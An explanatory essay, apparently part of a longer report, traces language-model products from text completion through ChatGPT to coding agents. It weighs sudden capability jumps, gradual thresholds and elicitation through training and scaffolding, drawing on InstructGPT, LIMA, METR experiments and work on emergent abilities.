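# From Text Completion to Chat to Autonomous Agents: The Stages of AI Autonomy and Whether They Arrive by Crossing Thresholds

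## The three stages and what it would mean to cross a threshold

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers have built three broad kinds of product on such models. The earliest kind continued text that a person had started. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT hold a conversation, and agents use software tools to carry out tasks without a person watching each step. A common explanation is that each stage arrives when gradual gains in ability pass a level at which a new use becomes practical. Rival explanations are that the stages come from abrupt jumps in ability, or from new training methods and product design.

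### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the score of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which the formula converts to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software around the model then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, because always picking the most probable token makes the text generic and repetitive. If it picks "all", the software appends it and runs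 the model again on "So long and thanks for all", and now "the" has a probability of .77. A model writes everything this way, one token at a time, including sonnets and commands to delete files.

Training uses the same set-up on text that already exists. At each position, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of .44 gives a penalty of about 0.82, and .77 gives about 0.26. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.

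This first training produces a base model, which will answer a question if the text makes an answer the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt with "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:". "Charles" is then a probable next token, followed by "Darwin". Without such framing, a base model may just as easily continue with a second question.

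Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The assistant still predicts tokens. The chat software formats the conversation as one text, with the developer's standing instructions at the top and the user's latest message at the end, and the model continues it.

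### One request at three stages

Suppose a programmer has a failing test. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the output. This one fails because a function that totals an invoice returns the wrong sum whenever a discount applies.

In 2021 the programmer might have used GitHub Copilot, which continues code inside an editor. The programmer would delete the faulty lines, perhaps type a comment describing what the function should do, and wait for a suggestion. GitHub (2021) advertised suggestions of "whole lines or entire functions", based on the code already on the screen. Copilot used Codex, a descendant of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on far more source code. It did not run the code it suggested, and GitHub warned in an FAQ, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* (2021), that this code "may not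 even compile or run". Copilot also cut off files longer than a few hundred lines, so its input might include the function but not the code that broke it.

GitHub measured what the model could do by blanking out the bodies of Python functions that had good tests and letting Copilot fill them in. Copilot succeeded 43 percent of the time on the first try and 57 percent when allowed ten tries. The extra 14 points help only a user who can find out which of the ten attempts works, and in 2021 a person had to do that by running the tests by hand.

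With a chat assistant, the programmer pastes in the code and asks what is wrong. In the first sample conversation that OpenAI (2022) published with ChatGPT, for example, a user submits a fragment of code in the programming language Go and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT asks for more context, gets a little, and then suggests that a channel (a pipe between two parts of the program) never closes and offers a line to add. The user has to insert the line and run the program. But the pasted fragment already contains an instruction to close the channel, and the suggested line would not compile because it has a lower-case letter in the variable's name where the original has a capital. Running the code would have exposed the mistake immediately, but the assistant could not run it.

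An agent can carry out the task itself. In 2025, OpenAI reused the Codex name for a product of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), it reads and edits files and runs commands, including tests, in an isolated copy of the user's project, typically for one to thirty minutes. The programmer asks it to fix the test and does something else while it works.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the machinery. Around the model sits ordinary software, the scaffold (Bolin's word is "harness"). It assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model continues that text, and its output is either a final message or a request to use a tool. If the output requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In the invoice case the sequence might go like this:

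1. The model outputs a request to run the test. The scaffold runs it and appends the error report.
2. The model outputs a request to open the file with the faulty function, and the scaffold appends the contents.
3. The model outputs an edit, then another request to run the test.
4. The test fails differently. The new error report goes into the prompt, and the model outputs a second edit.
5. The test passes, the model outputs a message describing the change, and the loop stops.

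Each new prompt in an agent's loop contains the whole previous prompt with something added at the end, so the loop repeats token-by-token generation on a larger scale. A completion model extends a text only with its own guesses, but the agent's loop also adds output from a real computer that shows whether the last guess worked.

All three products therefore use next-token prediction, but the training, the scaffold and the checking changed. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using sample conversations that people wrote and alternative replies that they ranked. It trained the 2025 Codex model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, so that it would keep running tests until they passed. The scaffold grew from an editor plug-in to a program that executes commands. Part of the checking moved from the person to the machine, but OpenAI still called it "essential" for users to review all the agent's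 code before using it. A passing test shows that the code does what the test covers, and the person still has to judge the rest.

Here, "agent" means a language model that runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. This is close to the definition that the programmer Simon Willison settled on after months of avoiding the term because it lacked a clear one, as he recounts in *2025* (Willison, 2025). In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition. They compared OpenAI's description of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A fixed program that calls a model at certain steps could meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's.

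### Capability and autonomy

A better model is not necessarily more autonomous, so the three stages do not form a single scale. Capability is how well a system can perform a task, while autonomy is how far someone has set it up to act without human involvement.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also proposes a five-level scale, and argues that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. At the other extreme, the paper gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application without supervision.

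A single setting can change how much freedom an agent has. Willison reports that most coding agents ask the user to confirm almost every action by default. Users can turn these confirmations off, and Willison finds that the agent then feels like "a completely different product", although the model is the same. Cloud agents often run without confirmations from the start because they can't damage the user's own computer. How much freedom people give an agent depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as how often mistakes happen.

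Capability still constrains the choice. Leaving an agent alone for an hour is of little use if it goes wrong in the first five minutes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an assessment of an agent's capability should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows it. A rise in unsupervised use of these products is therefore weak evidence that they have become more capable, because users may have grown more trusting or a vendor may have changed a default.

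### Three explanations for a new stage

One explanation is a sudden jump, meaning an abrupt rise in the underlying ability, out of line with the earlier trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress a single advance delivers at once. Computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. The smallest size class in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* is "moderate", at 10 to 100 years, and a "large" discontinuity is at least 100. Less than four years separate Copilot from the 2025 Codex, so a jump in language models' ability could transform the products and still fall short of "moderate".

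AI Impacts also excludes measures that start at zero. When a new brand of scooter goes into production, the number of those scooters rises from none to one, which is an infinite jump by this method but not an interesting one. The first coding agent is the same kind of jump. To show a real jump, researchers need a measure on which older models already had scores, and a new model that scores far above the line through them. AI Impacts acknowledges that drawing that line takes judgement.

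On the second explanation ability rises smoothly and a use becomes worthwhile at some point along the way. AI Impacts pictures boats that improve a little every year until one of them can reach the next island. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives the idea a precise form. A user must decide in advance whether to rely on a model, without being able to see on which tasks it will err. The expected net benefit per task works out as

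$$\mathbb{E}[U] = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

where $R$, the "reliability ratio", rises with the model's quality. The user adopts the model if and only if $R \geq 1$. At $R = 0.9$ the expected benefit is about −0.11, and at 1.1 it is about +0.09. Benefit has crept up by a fifth of a unit while use has gone from nothing to full adoption. With many users, whose mistakes cost them different amounts, the thresholds would be spread out and total adoption would climb more gently.

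AI Impacts has an objection to arguments of this type. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, up to the point where the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Buyers would then see no great leap in value for money. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and is unsure how well the evidence supports it. Bullet speed may well still leap when the money arrives, which makes it harder to tell the explanations apart. If AI companies can see a valuable threshold ahead and spend heavily to reach it, the threshold itself may produce what looks like a sudden jump.

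The third explanation is elicitation combined with product design. Elicitation means getting more out of an existing model through prompting, further training or better tools. Aschenbrenner (2024) gave an early and influential version of this explanation, listing "unhobbling" gains, "from chatbot to agent", as a source of progress separate from computing power and better algorithms. On this view, much of the ability existed before anyone built the product that used it. ChatGPT's history partly fits. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 but built it on a model from a series that had finished training early that year.

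METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment that separates some of these factors (METR, 2024). It gave 195 tasks in programming, system administration and question answering to agents built on several versions of GPT-4. With the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5 percent of tasks, and the version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent. METR then improved the scaffold, adding tools and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. Success rose to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. Replacing the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 inside the full scaffold raised success about as much as OpenAI's further training had.

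In 2023, further training mattered a great deal, the choice of model mattered about equally, and scaffolding mattered much less. The 5 percent is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and some tasks were in the suite because a GPT-4 agent could do them. The finding about scaffolds has held up in a later test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial coding agents with METR's own scaffolds, one of which does little more than take an action, read the result and repeat. With the same model, neither product seemed to do better than METR's scaffolds. That counts against the idea that agents get their ability from scaffold design. Design may or may not be what attracts users; the test can't settle this, because success rates don't measure how pleasant a product is to use or how often it interrupts.

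These experiments suggest a general way to tell the explanations apart. If researchers hold the base model fixed and vary the training and the scaffold, any improvement is elicitation. If they hold the scaffold fixed and run a long series of models through it, they can see whether ability climbs steadily or breaks from its trend. They can measure ability by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. Testing the threshold account also requires a record of what people actually delegate. The account predicts that use will break from its trend while ability does not, and that people will delegate work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot before work where mistakes are harmful or hidden.

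Further training is the hardest case to classify. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that most of the progress in 2025 came from much longer runs of reinforcement learning on models of roughly unchanged size. By the definition above, this is elicitation, because the base model doesn't change. But a company that uses computing power meant for larger base models on this training is doing more than uncovering existing abilities, and some of the resulting ability may be new. More than one explanation can also apply at once. Training that raises a model's success rate from 5 percent of tasks to 30 percent is elicitation by METR's measurement, but if delegation becomes worthwhile at 25 percent, it also moves the model across a practical threshold.

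## From completing text to holding a conversation, 2018–2022

In 2018, developers mostly used language models as a starting point for building other systems. OpenAI's first GPT had about 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To make it answer questions about a passage, a developer had to train it further, typically on thousands of solved examples of that task, and then repeat the process for the next task. By the end of 2022, people with no technical background were typing requests to ChatGPT in everyday language.

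### Worked examples in a prompt

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers tried to avoid task-specific training by putting the task into the text and letting the model continue it, but the results were poor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 got 4 percent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test made of conversations about a passage. By 2020 the best specially trained systems scored more than 35 points higher on CoQA.

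Brown and colleagues built GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to see whether a much larger model would do better at this. Their main technique was few-shot prompting, in which the text given to the model (the prompt) includes some worked examples. A prompt for translation might pair "bread" with "pain" and "milk" with "lait", then end with "cheese" and a blank. The most likely continuation is "fromage", which is also the correct translation, so the model translates the word by predicting text as usual. The examples don't change the model's weights, and the same model can do a different task when given different examples.

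GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3 percent correctly when the prompt held only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with several. The last score was the highest any system had reached without looking things up. On CoQA it scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. The CoQA score therefore rose far more between GPT-2 and GPT-3 than it did when examples were added.

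Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and adding examples tended to help larger models more. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, including one that required judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Few-shot prompting is a clear case of elicitation because it leaves the model unchanged. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training. Recognition seems likely for translation, since examples that translate "bread" and "milk" into French don't contain the French for "cheese".

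### Questions answered with more questions

A base model given no examples often fails to follow a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with a list of similar requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. OpenAI printed this reply beside a better one from a newer model.

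This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises or essay topics, where the next line would be another topic. The model may well have been able to produce a decent explanation of the moon landing, but the prompt did not make one the most likely text to follow. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios that predicting the next word is "very different" from carrying out the task a user wants (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). His colleague John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that base models "basically do autocomplete", and that users therefore had to write a very good prompt with some examples.

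Code has this problem much less. A programmer who types a function's name and a comment saying what it should do has already written a good prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, the model behind GitHub Copilot, was trained on publicly available code. In such code, a comment like that is usually followed by a function that does what the comment describes, so Copilot could be useful without any training in following instructions. Mistakes were also easy to handle, since a programmer could ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021 as a preview for a limited number of users, more than a year before ChatGPT.

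Ordinary requests rarely come with so much context. To make a general assistant, developers had to either supply the context themselves or train the model to need less of it.

### An assistant made from a prompt alone

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic supplied the context by giving a base model a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much polishing. The user's message went at the end, and the model continued the pattern by writing the assistant's next reply.

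This was enough to produce a usable assistant, which also picked up behaviour the prompt didn't demonstrate. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the models did better with the prompt on a test of choosing harmless replies. Askell and colleagues didn't compare prompted and unprompted models in live conversation, because the unprompted ones would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of a reply. A model that doesn't stop there may go on to write the person's next message.

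The prompt's effect depended on the size of the model. Askell and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on Python programming problems, with and without the prompt. The smaller models did worse with it, apparently because its thousands of words of polite conversation interfered with the task. The two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better with it.

People also rated the prompted models in conversation by choosing the better of two replies. From about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, each doubling of model size raised the ratings by a similar amount, but they levelled off between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the raters, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, human preference had already become an imprecise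 measure of ability by 2021.

A long prompt has costs. It takes up space in every conversation, and the computer has to process it. Askell and colleagues found a way to build the prompt's effect into the weights, which they named context distillation. Simply training the model on the 14 conversations would not do the same job. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. If developers instead train the model on that list and then give it an empty prompt, it has no particular reason to begin with 64. Context distillation trains a second copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original would predict with it:

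$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy. The quantity $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and training pushes it towards zero. The copy came close to matching the model with the prompt, which raters preferred about 53 percent of the time.

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model imitates the kind of assistant its prompt describes, whether or not it has that assistant's abilities, so it might imply that it can book a flight. Correcting this requires feedback on the quality of the model's own replies, which a fixed set of invented conversations can't provide.

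### InstructGPT and learning from ranked answers

OpenAI obtained that signal by having people judge the model's output. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used their work to turn GPT-3 into a series of models named InstructGPT. Most of the requests used in training came from customers, who typed them into a test page for OpenAI's API, the paid service through which developers send text to its models. Contractors had to write requests for the first version because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. The training had three steps.

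1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is ordinary next-token training on a small, carefully chosen set of texts.
2. **Ranked answers and a reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine answers and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score.
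3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm named PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person wrote or ranked anything at this step.

Ranking gets a lot out of each contractor. Four ranked answers yield six pairs in which one answer beats another, and nine yield 36. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is

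$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is its score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer wins. Equal scores give a penalty of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the penalty falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower it rises to 2.13. Training on many such pairs produces scores that roughly track what the contractors liked. The match is far from perfect: tested on contractors whose rankings it had not seen, a reward model picked the winner about 70 percent of the time. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

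An imperfect reward model creates a danger in step 3, because the main model can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a second term from the score:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model from step 1. If the model has become ten times as likely to give some answer, the penalty is about 2.3 times $\beta$. The model can still change a great deal, but only where the increase in reward outweighs the penalty.

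Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered much of it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into step 3.

In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, on customers' prompts kept out of training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-3's answers by adding text before every request. Two of them spent an hour each competing to find text that would put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. GPT-3 did better with the winning text, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time.

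The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from people who were already using its earlier versions and many of the raters had helped to train it. Ouyang and colleagues found similar results when they used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and when they used raters who had produced none of the training data.

A small tuned model can win a preference test against GPT-3 and still be far less capable. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of four sizes on removing offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback, a narrow task with a right answer. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time and InstructGPT 35.6 percent. At about 1.3 billion, InstructGPT succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Nearly all the difference on this task came from size rather than tuning. Most of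 what OpenAI's customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming, where raters will usually prefer an answer that addresses the request to one that strays from it, even if a more capable model wrote the second.

The tuning did make the model better at keeping to a supplied text, which matters for everyday use. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in that text, GPT-3 made something up 41 percent of the time and InstructGPT 21 percent.

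### ChatGPT appears

OpenAI had an early InstructGPT model on its API in January 2021 and made newer ones the default a year later. When ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, developers had been able to try an instruction-following model for almost two years.

Conversation was not a new idea either. Google had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, though Schulman told Patel that these seemed mostly meant for fun, with the model playing a character, and could not help him with his code. DeepMind had recently presented Sparrow, which had learned from human feedback and could search the internet, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

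OpenAI's interest in chat grew out of WebGPT, a project that answered questions using a web browser. Schulman recalled that its users always wanted to ask follow-up questions, and that the model sometimes needed to respond with one. His team began building a conversational assistant on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT, but mixed sample conversations written by its trainers with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. Schulman thinks the dialogue format helped because it led trainers to make more consistent judgements, which made the model's behaviour more consistent. Most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague assignment for the people who write and rank the answers.

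OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT includes an example of how it differed from InstructGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. Both models presumably had the date of death in their weights, but only the chat-trained one used it to challenge the question.

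The people who made ChatGPT did not expect much of it. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of them describe it as a research preview that they had been careful not to oversell. Schulman said that its raw abilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, and that it was "more accessible and usable". Leike said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. He also said that they did not understand what was driving the enthusiasm and that he would love to know.

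Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI had finished training the much stronger GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so few people at the company were excited about a chatbot that ran on the weaker model. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested it, and "no one really raved about it". He attributed its later success mainly to ease of use. He added that users taught one another what to do with it, and that it made things up a little less often than earlier models, which left it "maybe slightly above threshold".

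Leike's "same basic models" needs a qualification, because their further training differed. One model developers had been using, davinci-002, was trained on demonstrations and highly rated samples of model output. Its successor, davinci-003, came out only shortly before ChatGPT. It was the first of the two to use full reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to a company blog quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Schulman told Patel that davinci-003 with a chat interface would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although it was worse at facts and at recognising its own limits.

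### Does chat training add ability?

In its January 2022 post, OpenAI suggested thinking of InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. It reasoned that the tuning had little opportunity to teach the model anything new, because it used less than 2 percent as much computing power and data as pretraining. This supports OpenAI's view but doesn't prove it, since a small amount of well-targeted training could still matter a lot.

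In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, the later training should need only a small number of examples. They trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without rankings or reinforcement learning. Many of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote others themselves.

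People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of those with davinci-003. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with more than one exchange. The model could still hold one, but in six conversations out of ten it lost track of the request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set. The share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Those 30 dialogues probably did not teach the model to converse from nothing, since LLaMA's training data presumably already included a great many conversations.

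Zhou and colleagues conceded that unlucky token sampling or a hostile prompt often led LIMA to give a weak answer, and that commercial products were more robust. The comparison also relied on preference judgments, and many of the test prompts asked for advice, stories, or other responses where style matters a lot.

Results differ on tests with right answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The copies with task-specific examples did far better on those tasks, so teaching a model how an assistant talks is evidently not enough to bring out everything the base model can do. Because 1,000 mathematics problems is so few, the result is still compatible with the view that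 the model had most of the necessary mathematics beforehand. But on many tasks, scores kept rising as the researchers added more training data. This is harder to reconcile with that view, because a model that only needed to learn the right format should have stopped improving after a few examples.

Researchers were still divided in 2026 over whether later training does anything besides elicit abilities the model gained in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence for the hypothesis that it does not, including findings that training on demonstrations mainly changes the probabilities of words that carry style, and that attempts to force new facts into a model at this stage tend to make it invent more. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no amount of later training can elicit an ability which pretraining never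 supplied. That is nearly true by definition, because nothing can elicit an ability that isn't there, so it doesn't settle whether later training can also add new ones.

Some findings suggest that it does. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and assistants lies in a narrow band of stylistic words, but finds that the ability to reason may go deeper. The models it studies, of a kind that became common later, were trained well beyond chat, with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) mentions a 2025 study by Ackerman and Panickssery in which later training gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing. In its own experiments, however, later training left some models' internal representation of a text largely intact but reduced the information available at the point where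 the model produces its answer. If training can damage the route from stored information to answer, it can presumably also improve it, and a user would have trouble telling that improvement from a new ability.

Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "ability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with something measurable. They ask how long a computer program has to be to perform a task at a given level when the program may use the model's weights for free:

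$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use them. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or replacement weights it contains. A program that solves school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be enormous. If a short program is enough when it can use a base model, most of the necessary information was already in that model.

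Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured this on mathematics, translation and instruction following, using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, which supports the hypothesis. But getting the best available performance out of a base model typically took megabytes and sometimes gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level.

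A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, so an addition measured in gigabytes is comparable in size to the model itself. It would be odd to describe such an addition as merely surfacing what the model contains. However, the measured program sizes are upper limits, because no method can guarantee finding the shortest program, and much shorter ones might exist. The measure also ignores the work of finding the program. It may take a great deal of data and computing power to discover a prompt or a small set of weights that fits into a few kilobytes.

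The evidence mostly favours the view that chat training in 2022 elicited knowledge the models already had from pretraining. A modest amount of tuning made that knowledge available to people who could not write elaborate prompts. The elicitation hypothesis looks weaker for tasks with several steps and right answers, which agents later depended on.

### Which explanation fits the move to chat

There is little sign of a sudden jump in ability around November 2022. The most direct evidence against one is Schulman's remark about benchmarks, which comes from the company that made the product, but companies seldom play down their own launches. Earlier progress also looks gradual. GPT-3's scores rose fairly smoothly with model size on most tasks, as did Askell and colleagues' ratings.

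Elicitation and product design explain the timing much better. Between the API models and ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversational training and released the result on a free public web page. Because it made these changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Liam Fedus, another researcher Heaven interviewed, thought the conversational data had made a big difference. The lukewarm test among friends and relatives suggests that even the finished assistant did not impress everyone, and that much of its success came from users showing one another what it could do.

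Schulman's comment that ChatGPT made things up slightly less often than a tolerable limit gives the threshold account some support. If he is right, a small improvement in accuracy may have had a large effect on use. But the largest measured drop in how often models made things up, from 41 to 21 percent, was in the InstructGPT models, which became the API's default in January 2022 and did not attract a mass audience. The comparison is unfair, though, because those models had no free chat page. A fair test would have been to give InstructGPT such a page that January and see whether the public used it.

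A threshold in ability is easier to see a few years earlier. Askell and colleagues' prompt made small models worse at programming and large ones better, so a base model had to reach a certain size before it could act as an assistant without getting worse at other tasks. The largest models had passed that point by 2021. In 2019, the same free web page would have given the public GPT-2, which scored 4 percent on factual questions.

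## The dispute over abilities that appear suddenly, 2020–2026

On most tasks, GPT-3's scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic was an exception. Brown and colleagues gave each of the eight models sets of 2,000 addition problems, with 50 worked examples in the prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the sum exactly. The table gives the results for five of the models.

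| Parameters | Two-digit sums correct | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a fifty-fold increase in size raised the score on three-digit addition by less than one percentage point. The last step, to a model 13 times larger, raised it by 72 points. Memorised answers can't account for much of this jump, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. GPT-3's errors also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

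By contrast, loss, the average penalty in next-token prediction, falls along a smooth, predictable curve as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a smooth fall even in the loss on correct answers to arithmetic problems. It also describes "phases of learning" in models of the GPT-3 family, which were asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave no significant probability to the right names, larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

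A developer could therefore forecast the next model's loss accurately without knowing whether the model could add. The same might be true of dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious software, which is why the question also interests people who aren't concerned with arithmetic. If abilities do arrive without warning, a new stage of autonomy might too.

### Abilities found only in large models

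Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and researchers have argued about it under that name since. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a typical chart, scores stay close to the level of random guessing up to a certain model size, then rise well above that level.

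They collected dozens of cases from earlier work. The table lists some of them, with the scale at which each ability appeared. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
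| Following new instructions, after training on others | FLAN | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Mathematical word problems, with reasoning written out first | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

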